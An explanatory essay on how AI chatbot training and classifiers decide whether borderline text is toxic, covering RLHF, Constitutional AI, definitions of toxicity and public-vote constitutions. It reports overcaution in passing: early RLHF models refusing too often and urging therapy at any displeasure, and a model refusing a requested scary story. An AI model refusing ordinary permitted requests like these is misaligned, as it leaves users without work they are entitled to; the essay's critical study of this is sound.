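# Judging whether content is toxic when general AI principles do not settle the case

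## How general principles become judgements about single texts

Companies that build AI chatbots set principles for how these programs should behave, such as helping users and not causing harm, without naming particular cases. One of the harms covered is toxic text, which is writing that somebody judges rude, demeaning, hateful or otherwise harmful to readers, though exact definitions differ. Few people object to the principles, but many disagree about whether a given joke, quotation or insult is toxic, and whether a chatbot may write it anyway. These disagreements arise at particular points in a chatbot's development.

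### Learning from choices between two answers

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web and books, by having it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. It can then continue almost any text, including by adding more abuse to an abusive message. This stage of training does not distinguish good answers from ones that are merely likely.

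In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The raters were crowdworkers, people who take small paid jobs through online platforms. A worker typed a message, saw two answers from the model, picked one and continued the conversation from there. The first batch of data held about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

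Workers cannot rate every answer a model will ever give, so the developers train a second model to predict their choices. This is the reward model (the Anthropic papers call it a preference model). It takes a conversation with an answer at the end and returns a single number, *r*. The difference between two such numbers gives the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

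The reward model predicts an even split when the two scores are equal, about 73% of choices for A when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The language model then goes through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. The full reward in the Anthropic work was

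$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0)$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the model at the start, and $\lambda$ sets the price of drifting. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001, so low that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

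The whole process therefore rests on a large number of verdicts about single answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) objects that a choice between two answers does not record why the rater made it, or which consideration outweighed another. A rater who rejects a joke because it is cruel produces the same data as one who rejects it because it isn't funny.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

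Raters need some idea of what "better" means. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed three words for it that are still used. A *helpful* assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as long as this isn't harmful, and asks for details when it needs them. An *honest* one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of uncertainty. A *harmless* one is not offensive or discriminatory, either openly or through subtext or bias. It also politely refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences.

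Askell and colleagues called the criteria "subtle and ambiguous" and wrote that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures and depends on the request, the user, the time and the place. In their view, whoever deploys the system is responsible for defining harm.

They also sorted the conflicts between the three criteria by who is involved. Some arise within one person, as when an honest answer hurts the feelings of the person it helps. Others arise between people, as when helping one user to build a bomb harms everybody near it. They considered conflicts within one person superficial if helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all reduce to that person's interests. Conflicts between people do not disappear this way, because any two people want at least some incompatible things.

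Four months later the feedback study used "helpful" and "harmless" without defining either more precisely. Bai and colleagues wanted to test training methods, and they mostly let the workers interpret both words as they saw fit. They hoped that a variety of views and the wisdom of the crowd would serve about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The workers got some guidance (the assistant should be polite, for instance, and should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour), and the researchers discussed difficult cases with a select group of them over Slack. But the researchers chose that group for the quality of their writing and never screened anyone for agreement with a set of correct labels. Early on, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data.

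The researchers later labelled roughly 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They rightly called this agreement poor. However, it isn't a reliable measure of disagreement about toxicity, because the comparisons came from a pool that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, and the researchers suspected their sample was unusually hard.

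Some details of the collection matter more for borderline texts than the headline figure. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, and the researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest preference. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but it kept many close calls out of the reward model's training data, even though the model later had to score such cases.

On the harmlessness task, the workers also tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* of its two answers. The data therefore showed plenty about what to avoid and very little about how to answer an awkward request well. Refusing is the easiest way to avoid harm, and the models learned to do it too often. Many early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

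### Constitutional AI

At the end of 2022 Anthropic tried to do without human labels for harm altogether. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced them with a short written list of principles, the constitution, and had models apply it. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The procedure has two phases, and the first runs like this:

1. A model with training only in helpfulness receives a request that invites a harmful answer. The researchers used 182,831 of these; crowdworkers had written about 42,500 and a model generated the rest.
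2. The model answers, often harmfully.
3. The training program draws one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer under it. One principle asks for ways in which the answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal".
4. The model rewrites the answer in the light of its critique.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until there are four revisions, with a fresh draw each time.
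6. The researchers train a new model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

One of the published examples starts with a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model's first answer gives tips. The first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks, and the second critique describes that response as perfect. The third critique recommends stronger discouragement and a reminder that theft is illegal, and the third revision adds both. The fourth critique, which seems to come from a principle about young children, describes the talk of illegality as too intense, although nothing in the request suggests that a child is involved. The last revision removes it. If the principles had been drawn in a different order, the final text might well have kept the reminder. Bai and colleagues observed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even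 though the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

In the second phase, the new model produces two answers to each request. A feedback model then replaces the human rater. It receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers as options A and B. The probabilities it assigns to the options become the label, for example 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The researchers mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as before. They also tried having the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing. It then assigned one option a probability close to 1, which was more confident than its accuracy justified, and the researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

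This procedure does not rank the principles. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2023), a post that set out the longer list behind the commercial chatbot, addressed priorities by explaining that the model draws one principle at a time and sees each one many times during training. Where two principles conflict, the trained model ends up with some blend of the verdicts that each produced when it was drawn.

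A person or a model still has to read the principle and apply it to each text. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) places this interpretation in two steps, when a model critiques an answer and when it judges between two answers. The paper gives the example of the rule "minimize harm". A model might take harm to mean only physical injury, or might include hurt feelings and damage to a reputation, and the procedure does not require the same reading in every case. A written constitution makes the principles public, which is an improvement on tens of thousands of private labels, but the model now has the latitude that the crowdworkers had.

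Crowdworkers judged the resulting models significantly more harmless than the models trained with human harm labels. But harmlessness scores depend partly on the instructions raters receive. These workers were told to choose, between two equally harmless answers, the one that engaged with the request over the one that dodged it, whereas workers in the earlier study simply chose the more harmless answer. Bai and colleagues believed that this change alone shrank the measured gap in harmlessness between two kinds of older model.

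This describes the original form of the method. Anthropic says its approach has "evolved significantly" since, and in January 2026 it published a new constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) summarises the change as a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. Claude now uses the constitution to write training data and rank possible responses, so the method still involves comparing particular answers.

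### Classifiers before and after the answer

Training makes a model likely to behave in certain ways but can't guarantee that it will, so developers also add separate checks. One such check is a content classifier, a program that takes a text and returns a label or score for a category such as hate or threats. It can screen the user's message and block it before it reaches the model, or screen the finished answer and withhold it before the user sees it. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "defence-in-depth" for layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, which is meant to limit the damage if one of them fails.

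A classifier's score becomes a decision only when somebody sets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the system allows a joke that scores 0.79 and blocks one that scores 0.81. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic text but also blocks more innocent jokes. The classifier usually learns to score texts from examples that people or other models have already labelled, so its judgements about single texts depend on earlier judgements of the same kind.

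Reward models can do this job too, as Askell and colleagues pointed out. In the feedback study, Bai and colleagues ran theirs on a public collection of a few thousand conversations whose chatbot replies were already labelled harmful or not harmful, and it gave the harmful replies significantly lower scores. They also found that they could turn away most strange or harmful requests by flagging whatever looked unlike ordinary ones, with few or no examples of harm to learn from. This is useful, but it can also flag an innocent user's request just because it is unusual.

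Tests of such abilities tend to favour clear cases. In their Constitutional AI work, Bai and colleagues used 254 conversations to test whether models could tell harmful from ethical behaviour by a chatbot. They included only conversations that both the crowdworker and an independent reviewer had given the lowest or highest possible harmfulness score, which left out borderline content.

### A wedding speech

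Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a wedding speech that teases the groom about his nationality, with jokes about his countrymen's cooking and punctuality.

During training, a rater might have to choose between two drafts, one with the jokes and one with a safe paragraph about friendship. A feedback model would compare them using a randomly drawn principle. Anthropic's 2023 list includes a principle that favours the answer with fewer stereotypes about groups of people, which counts against the jokes. Another favours the friendlier answer, which could easily be a warm, teasing speech. Once the chatbot is in use, a classifier might score the finished speech without any information about the groom.

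The jokes can stay the same while the circumstances change.

If the groom himself asked for jokes about his nationality, helpfulness favours writing the speech and making it funny, since a toast without the teasing fails at the task. Harmlessness is a reason to avoid offensive or discriminatory text, but it also depends on context, and the groom's request weighs in favour of the jokes. Some care is still needed. The groom may like the idea but dislike a particular line, and guests who share his nationality will be listening, so jokes about his own habits are safer than jokes about people of his nationality.

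**The user wants to post the text to a stranger.** The stranger has the groom's nationality, does not know the user and has not asked for anything. Helpfulness towards the user still favours writing the text as requested, but harmlessness towards the stranger favours refusing or offering a version without the jokes about nationality.

**The user wants existing jokes translated for a study of prejudice.** Helpfulness favours a faithful translation, because softening the jokes would distort the evidence. Harmlessness favours softening them or declining if it is read as a bar on producing offensive text. But harmlessness also depends on context, and it favours translating the jokes in full for a reader who means to study them rather than use them against anyone.

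## What the word "toxic" means and which cases its definitions leave open

Two careful raters could disagree about whether the wedding jokes are toxic simply because they understand the word differently. Researchers and companies use "toxic" for rudeness, attacks on minorities, text that upsets readers, text that does damage, and anything that breaks a company's rules. These meanings largely overlap, but many hard-to-judge texts are toxic under some of them and not under others.

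### Comments that make people leave

The most influential definition comes from Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave the discussion.

In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) trace Jigsaw's view of abuse as something that drives people out of conversations to a meeting between its developers and women whom the online harassment campaign Gamergate had targeted. The harassers were trying to silence these women.

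At least ten crowdworkers then rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Their instructions, which differed slightly from the published definition, covered any comment that was rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that a comment meets the published definition only if it is both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas the raters needed just one of the two. The score estimates how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic, so a comment that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily more abusive than one that scores 0.6.

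Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably make people leave. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations drew more replies than others. This is a good objection to treating whether people leave as a property of the text, but a weaker one to Jigsaw's original concern, because a thread can grow while the people under attack leave it.

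Perspective is still running in October 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December, and Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February. Its definition of toxicity will probably stay in use after that, because Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and the most widely used open alternative was trained on Jigsaw's data.

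### Target, reaction, effect and rule

Hate speech differs from toxicity in that it must attack people for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or disability, but need not be rude. OpenAI's moderation policy treats hateful content about chess players, who are not a protected group, as harassment rather than hate. Alexander Brown, in *What is Hate Speech? Part 2*, rejects the idea that hate speech laws in effect punish an emotion, although the term suggests that the speaker must feel hatred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) lists among the difficult questions whether speech against a dominant group can qualify as hate speech.

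Offensiveness depends on the reader's reaction. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* and found that groups with a history of being harassed, such as LGBTQ+ people, were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. If offence is the test, a text can be toxic for one reader and not for another without either being mistaken.

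Other definitions are based on a text's effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* entry describes several that focus on harm to the targets, including discrimination and damage to their ability to take part in democratic debate. Such definitions are difficult to apply before a text has had any effect. Justice Everywhere's *Does hate speech express hate?* raises the related worry that people may want to identify hate speech even where the usual harm does not follow.

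Finally, "toxic" can mean that a text breaks a written policy. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe the long rulebooks they wrote at Cisco. Their harassment rule requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening, so a bomb threat with no identifiable target does not count as harassment.

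Four texts are enough to separate every pair of definitions. The last column applies Cisco's harassment rule.

| Text and what happens | Rude and likely to drive people away | Attacks a protected characteristic | Offends its readers | Does harm | Breaks the harassment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only an idiot opens like that", posted once to chess beginners, who take offence, leave the thread and forget about it by evening | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
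| A vicious joke about an ethnic group, told once among friends who enjoy it and never repeat it | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A polite but false warning about a restaurant, by somebody who believes it, which ruins the owner | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Repeated threats to a named colleague, which a spam filter deletes before anybody reads them | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of these verdicts are open to argument. Whether the joke attacks an ethnic group does not depend on its effects, but someone could still argue that it does harm by making the friends a little more comfortable with contempt.

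### A word that describes and condemns

Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example. Someone who calls a remark cruel is saying that the speaker hurt somebody and either meant to or didn't care, and is also condemning the remark. "Loud" mostly describes, and "wrong" only evaluates. "Toxic" is thick too, because someone who calls a text toxic is both describing it as rude or demeaning and condemning it.

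A single label can therefore hide the answers to three separate questions:

- What does the text do? It might insult somebody, repeat a slur or describe a killing.
- Is that bad, in these circumstances?
- May a model produce it?

Two raters can label the same text differently only because they use the word "toxic" differently. For example, they may agree that an insult aimed at Nazis is contemptuous, that Nazis deserve contempt, and that a chatbot may write it. One may still label it "toxic" because it is rude, while the other labels it "not toxic" because she approves of the remark and thinks the word would condemn it.

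Raters can also agree that a text is toxic but disagree about whether a model should write it. Two raters may both call a racist speech toxic, while only one would let a model write it for the villain of a novel. A toxic text can be permissible, and a polite message that gives voters the wrong election date is impermissible without being toxic.

Tech Policy Press' *Examining the use of the words health and toxicity in content moderation* reports the criticism that platforms present toxicity as scientific and measurable, although each reader interprets the definition through their own values. The criticism seems right to me, particularly because a score of 0.8 looks like a measurement but partly predicts disapproval.

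One possible remedy is to label only what a text does. Perspective partly does this by giving separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. This helps more with profanity, which is fairly easy to recognise, than with insults, because people who think a criticism is fair may not regard it as an insult. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw gives each attribute a one-sentence definition and does not explain how the attributes differ.

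### The cases that raters found ambiguous

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran into these problems when they applied Perspective's definition to machine-written text in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Contractors read the opening of a text from the web and a language model's continuation, then judged whether the continuation was toxic. The instructions covered some difficult cases. For example, if the opening insults an invented people and the continuation praises their folk songs, the continuation is not toxic. The researchers still listed types of text that the instructions did not settle.

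**Neutral reporting** was one of them. A sentence in the study reported that people more than 1.5 km away had heard a motorbike strike and kill a man. Three raters called it non-toxic, two called it toxic and two were unsure. Nobody in the sentence is rude to anyone, so it doesn't meet the published definition of toxic. But the raters' instructions had the same "or otherwise" as Jigsaw's, and a gruesome detail might well make a reader stop reading. News about war and crime will often have this problem. A rater who treats unpleasant facts as toxic penalises accurate reporting.

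**Quotation** involves the difference between *use* and *mention*. A person who shouts a slur at a neighbour uses it, while a witness who repeats it to the police mentions it, reporting the word without calling anyone by it. The witness's statement isn't toxic under a definition based on attacks, but it might be under one based on offence, since some readers find the word painful wherever it appears.

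Software often misses this distinction. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective labelled counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful messages) as hateful. More capable models can also disagree. One user in Berlin and Swanda's data quoted a slur from a song lyric and asked whether it was normal to hear it in music. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled this hateful content, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as a report about music. Berlin and Swanda judged Claude's label correct because their rules exempt reporting on hate speech.

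Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, argue that one good reason is enough to show that a text is toxic, while a verdict of "not toxic" needs all of its supporting reasons to hold. This works if each reason takes context into account, but not if "contains a slur" is sufficient by itself, because the witness's statement, which only quotes a slur, would then count as toxic. A slur in quotation marks can still be an attack, as when someone posts one under a stranger's photograph.

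**Satire** is harder to recognise because the writer does use the words but doesn't mean them. A mock speech by a racist landlord may contain the same sentences as a real one. Another text in the DeepMind study called for changing the law to cap sentences for brutal rapes at 364 days in prison, then complained that not enough had been done to protect women. It reads most naturally as bitter sarcasm. Three raters called it non-toxic, three were unsure and one called it very toxic. Knowing where the text came from would probably have helped them. Even obvious satire can hurt the people whose stereotype it borrows, so recognising it doesn't always settle whether it is toxic.

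**Discriminatory political opinions** can be polite and clear. A post might argue, calmly and with statistics, that disabled people are a burden on the economy. Cisco's rulebook explicitly includes this claim under hate speech. A rater who looks for rudeness may find none, and another may think that arguments about public spending should stay open even when their conclusions are ugly. *Conceptual frontiers in the understanding of hate speech* gives a more contested example, the assertion "Transwomen are not women". Supporters and opponents mostly agree on what the sentence means but disagree about whether asserting it is an attack on people or part of a legitimate debate, and more context may not resolve that disagreement.

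**Rudeness towards a hateful group** is nearly the reverse case, because the manner is offensive but few people want to defend the target. "Nazis are pathetic cowards" is rude, so it may well be toxic under the raters' version of Perspective's definition. It isn't hate speech on most definitions, because being a Nazi is not a protected characteristic. Company policies and benchmarks also differ. OpenAI's harassment category covers harassing language "towards any target", while AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, accepts answers that demean people for their political affiliation. I would call the sentence rude and permissible, but a single toxic/non-toxic label cannot express both judgments.

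**Sexual-health material** is often labelled toxic because of where it appears. An article on how to use a condom doesn't insult anyone. Welbl and colleagues observed that sexually explicit text is undesirable in many applications, but that this doesn't make it toxic. Developers of a maths tutor for children can exclude the article for reasons other than toxicity. But if they label it toxic and someone later trains a general classifier on their labels, a clinic's chatbot that uses the classifier could block the advice it was built to give. Jigsaw avoided some of this confusion by having crowdworkers mark sexually explicit text separately.

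Welbl and colleagues thought clearer instructions would probably increase agreement, though they expected experts might still disagree. Clearer instructions seem most likely to help with reporting and quotation, where a rater mainly needs to know whether an exception applies, and much less likely to help with political opinion.

### Text without a speaker

Readers of a person's post can often tell who wrote it, what else that person has written and whom the post addresses. Welbl and colleagues noted that generated text may have neither a human author nor preceding context. This matters most for definitions that depend on a speaker's intent, but it affects the others too.

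Reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with affection, are difficult to classify because whether their use is acceptable depends heavily on who is speaking. Welbl and colleagues reasoned that because a language model has no identity, it cannot safely generate reclaimed slurs, even where some people could use them. They acknowledged that this position would be wrong for some applications.

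Their reasoning suits a model that continues a random web text, but it is less suited to a chatbot helping somebody write. If a gay comedian asks for help with a routine full of words that he uses about himself, he is the speaker, not the model, so it would be a mistake to remove the words on the grounds that the model cannot reclaim them.

A private chat may also lack an audience, since the only reader is usually the user, who asked for the text. Perspective's definition fits poorly here because there is no group discussion for anybody to leave. Welbl and colleagues also warned that the classifier was being used outside its intended purpose, which was to score comments in forums and discussions. But a user can post a private answer publicly within seconds, and the model has to produce or refuse the text before that happens, often with no information about who will read it.

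### Intent and content as separate labels

Even when the model has no clear intent, the user often does. Berlin and Swanda therefore give each conversation two yes-or-no labels for each type of harm. *Intent* means an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and *content* means harmful material that appears in the conversation. Both labels cover the whole conversation, because a harmful purpose can emerge gradually over several messages. The four combinations look like this for harassment:

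| | Harmful content appears | No harmful content appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful intent** | A user uploads a real person's photograph and asks a "rude" chatbot to describe it abusively, and the chatbot replies with slurs. | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker, and the chatbot refuses. |
| **No harmful intent** | A user asks for a summary of a public forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse against a real person. | A student asks why bullying hurts people, and the chatbot explains without insulting anybody. |

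A system with a single label could mark both the refused request and the abusive summary as "harassment", although they call for different responses. The operator of a public chatbot may only need to keep harmful content from its users, since asking for it is not necessarily a violation. A company might also want to record refused requests, so that its security team can notice an employee who keeps making them.

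Both labels can be hard to assign. Raters have to infer intent from what the user types, and in some of the conversations that Berlin and Swanda could not resolve, the label depended on how suspicious the rater already was of the user. Raters labeling content must again distinguish use from mention. After reviewing disagreements, Berlin and Swanda ruled that a threat quoted in order to report it is not harmful content, and that asking a model to polish a threat shows harmful intent.

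The two labels also don't settle whether a request should be allowed. In the earlier example of jokes translated for a study of prejudice, the user has no harmful intent, but the translation may contain harmful content. A developer who blocks all harmful content will refuse the request, while one who blocks only requests made with harmful intent must decide how much to trust a user who claims to be a scholar.

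## What people agree on when they agree on principles

Anthropic's staff chose the principles in the company's 2023 constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public could write a constitution instead. The study found broad agreement, including on the principle that a chatbot should choose the least toxic response. It is less clear whether the people who agreed would call a particular joke toxic.

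### A constitution by public vote

Researchers from the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic recruited 1,002 US adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, an open-source website for collecting opinions from large groups. They read short statements by others, voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each, and could add their own statements but not reply to anyone. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

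The researchers began with 21 statements of their own as examples of what was suitable. One said that the AI should not say racist or sexist things. Another said that it should protect free speech, even when faced with potentially harmful or offensive content. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, and irrelevant, hateful or offensive statements, which left 275. This meant that the moderators had to judge which statements were offensive before the public could vote on how a chatbot should handle offensive text.

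Polis does not simply count votes. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain that the software places participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted and then divides them into groups of people with similar votes. In this study it found two groups. It then gives each statement a *group-aware consensus* score:

$$C(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g(s)}{2 + N_g(s)}$$

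Here $A_g(s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with statement $s$, and $N_g(s)$ is the number in that group who voted on it. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. The added 1 and 2 set each group's estimate to one half before anyone has voted and have little effect once many people have. The score is therefore roughly the product of the groups' agreement rates. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that the aim is to favour statements with 70–80% support in every group over statements that a few large groups push through.

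In the first two rows of this table, 65% of all participants support each statement, but the one with even support scores higher.

| Size of the two groups | Agreement in each | Overall agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 65% and 65% | 65% | 0.42 |
| 50 and 50 | 90% and 40% | 65% | 0.36 |
| 70 and 30 | 60% and 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 70 and 30 | 43% and 100% | 60% | 0.43 |

The last two rows come from *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), which found that the product can favour uneven support when the groups differ in size. A statement that most of the larger group rejects scores higher than one that 60% of each group accepts. Remesh, a similar platform, avoids this by using the lowest rate of agreement in any group instead of the product.

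The score also protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose 5% of the people in each group belong to a minority that is often harassed online, and all of them reject a statement that everybody else supports. The statement still scores about 0.90. This matters for toxicity because, in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, groups with a history of harassment were more likely to flag comments. Blair and colleagues propose splitting the participants once for each statement they voted on and averaging the results.

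Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by score and took the top ones until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. With two groups, a statement needed about 85% agreement in both, or at least 72% in one if the other was unanimous. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced a list of 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

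They then trained two models in the same way, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information.

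The models sometimes handled the same request very differently. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The public's model apologised and declined, probably because its constitution favours the response that is "least scary". Probably few of the people who supported that idea wanted the model to refuse users who ask for ghost stories. The researchers didn't show them examples of how a model might behave, so they had no chance to see this effect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it.

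### Which statements get through

One rejected statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues list both among the statements on which the two groups did not agree. They do not explain why the final constitution also omits the statement about free speech. The constitution keeps the statement about racism and sexism in a merged form, alongside principles against hate speech, bigotry and toxicity.

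The two rejected statements are no more specific than "most fair and impartial", which was included. But each of them ranks one value above another, and the free-speech statement also explicitly means accepting offensive content. "Least toxic" mentions no such downside, so someone who would forbid the wedding jokes from the earlier example and someone who would allow them can both vote for it.

The general argument that vague wording makes agreement easier goes like this:

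1. People agree with a statement if they find it acceptable as they read it.
2. A vague statement allows more readings, so more people can find an acceptable one.
3. The vote records that they agreed but not how they read the statement.
4. A high score is therefore compatible with disagreement about every case on which the readings differ.

Suppose people vote on two statements, "The AI should not write hateful jokes" and "The AI should not joke about a groom's nationality, even at his request", with invented percentages. If 95% of one group and 90% of the other agree with the first, it scores about 0.86 and becomes a principle. The second leaves no room for a voter's own exceptions, and if 85% and 45% agree with it, it scores 0.38 and fails. Any method that selects statements by agreement will favour the first kind if people differ about the exceptions. Polis adds to this effect by limiting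 statements to 140 characters, which leaves little room to spell out exceptions.

However, fairly specific statements can also win agreement. The public's constitution tells the model not to show users how to harm themselves, and few people would object to that. A vague statement may also lose support because people who can't tell what it means choose "pass". Huang and colleagues did not analyse the passes or test different wordings of the same idea, so their study doesn't show how much of the agreement was due to wording.

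Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, goes further and argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". Her warning about bland, widely acceptable statements mainly concerns experiments in which a language model writes them, whereas people wrote most of the statements in the constitution study. But she also describes a Dutch civic organiser who gave up on Polis after one trial. He saw no substantive connection between the points of consensus the software had identified, and did not think "consensus" was the right word. Connor found no other public criticism like his, but it applies to the public's constitution too, because participants approved its ideas one at a time and never decided what should happen when two of them conflict.

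### Asking about actual answers

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged responses instead of principles. They didn't have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because the ideal behaviour might be subjective, and ranked four possible responses to each. OpenAI's model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec.

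People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and especially often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This is better evidence about cases than a vote on principles, but the 80% measures how often people agreed with one model's reading of the Model Spec, not how often they agreed with one another. OpenAI notes that the document leaves room for interpretation, and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read it. One passage says that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and a strict reader and a lenient one could both claim to follow this while ranking the same answers differently.

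A ranking also doesn't include the reasons behind it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who announces, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the AI says that it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In a longer one, it asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. An annotator preferred the longer response because the other one seemed snarky and dismissive, not because of the extra detail.

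Bell and colleagues therefore built a constitution partly from the reasons people gave for their choices. A language model turned each reason into one or more candidate principles. The researchers grouped similar candidates, had a model summarise each group, and kept the principles that best predicted which answers people had chosen. They added principles from a survey in which people described, in general terms, how AI should behave. For comparison, they built a second constitution from the choices alone. Each constitution had ten principles.

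When 51 people compared the two constitutions side by side, about 80% preferred the first, both for themselves and for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated individual principles from both constitutions, without knowing which one each came from, and showed no such preference. Their average personal agreement was 4.4 out of 5 for principles from the first and 4.6 for those from the second, which was not a significant difference.

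Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people accept almost any reasonable principle on its own and reveal their priorities only when they have to choose between principles. Either way, high ratings for single principles are a poor guide to how a model will behave. The researchers trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts, many of them highly toxic. By their own count, 11% of the first model's responses contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of the second's.

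People also mention different values depending on how the question is put. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the general statements in the survey, but in 0.7% of the reasons for choosing one answer over another. For safety, the figures were 10.7% and 2.5%. Current models already avoid most obviously unfair or dangerous answers, so two ordinary answers rarely differ in these respects. The gap therefore doesn't mean that people care less about fairness and safety than they claim.

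### One concept, several conceptions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described this kind of agreement by distinguishing the *concept* of justice from particular *conceptions* of it. People with very different views can share the concept, agreeing that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. Their conceptions differ on which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

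The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the same distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) to explain how people can follow a general instruction. A father who tells his children to treat others fairly gives them the concept of fairness and leaves them to work out a conception of it. He has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean to limit the instruction to those. If his children later convince him that something he used to approve of is unfair, he can say that his instruction covered it all along.

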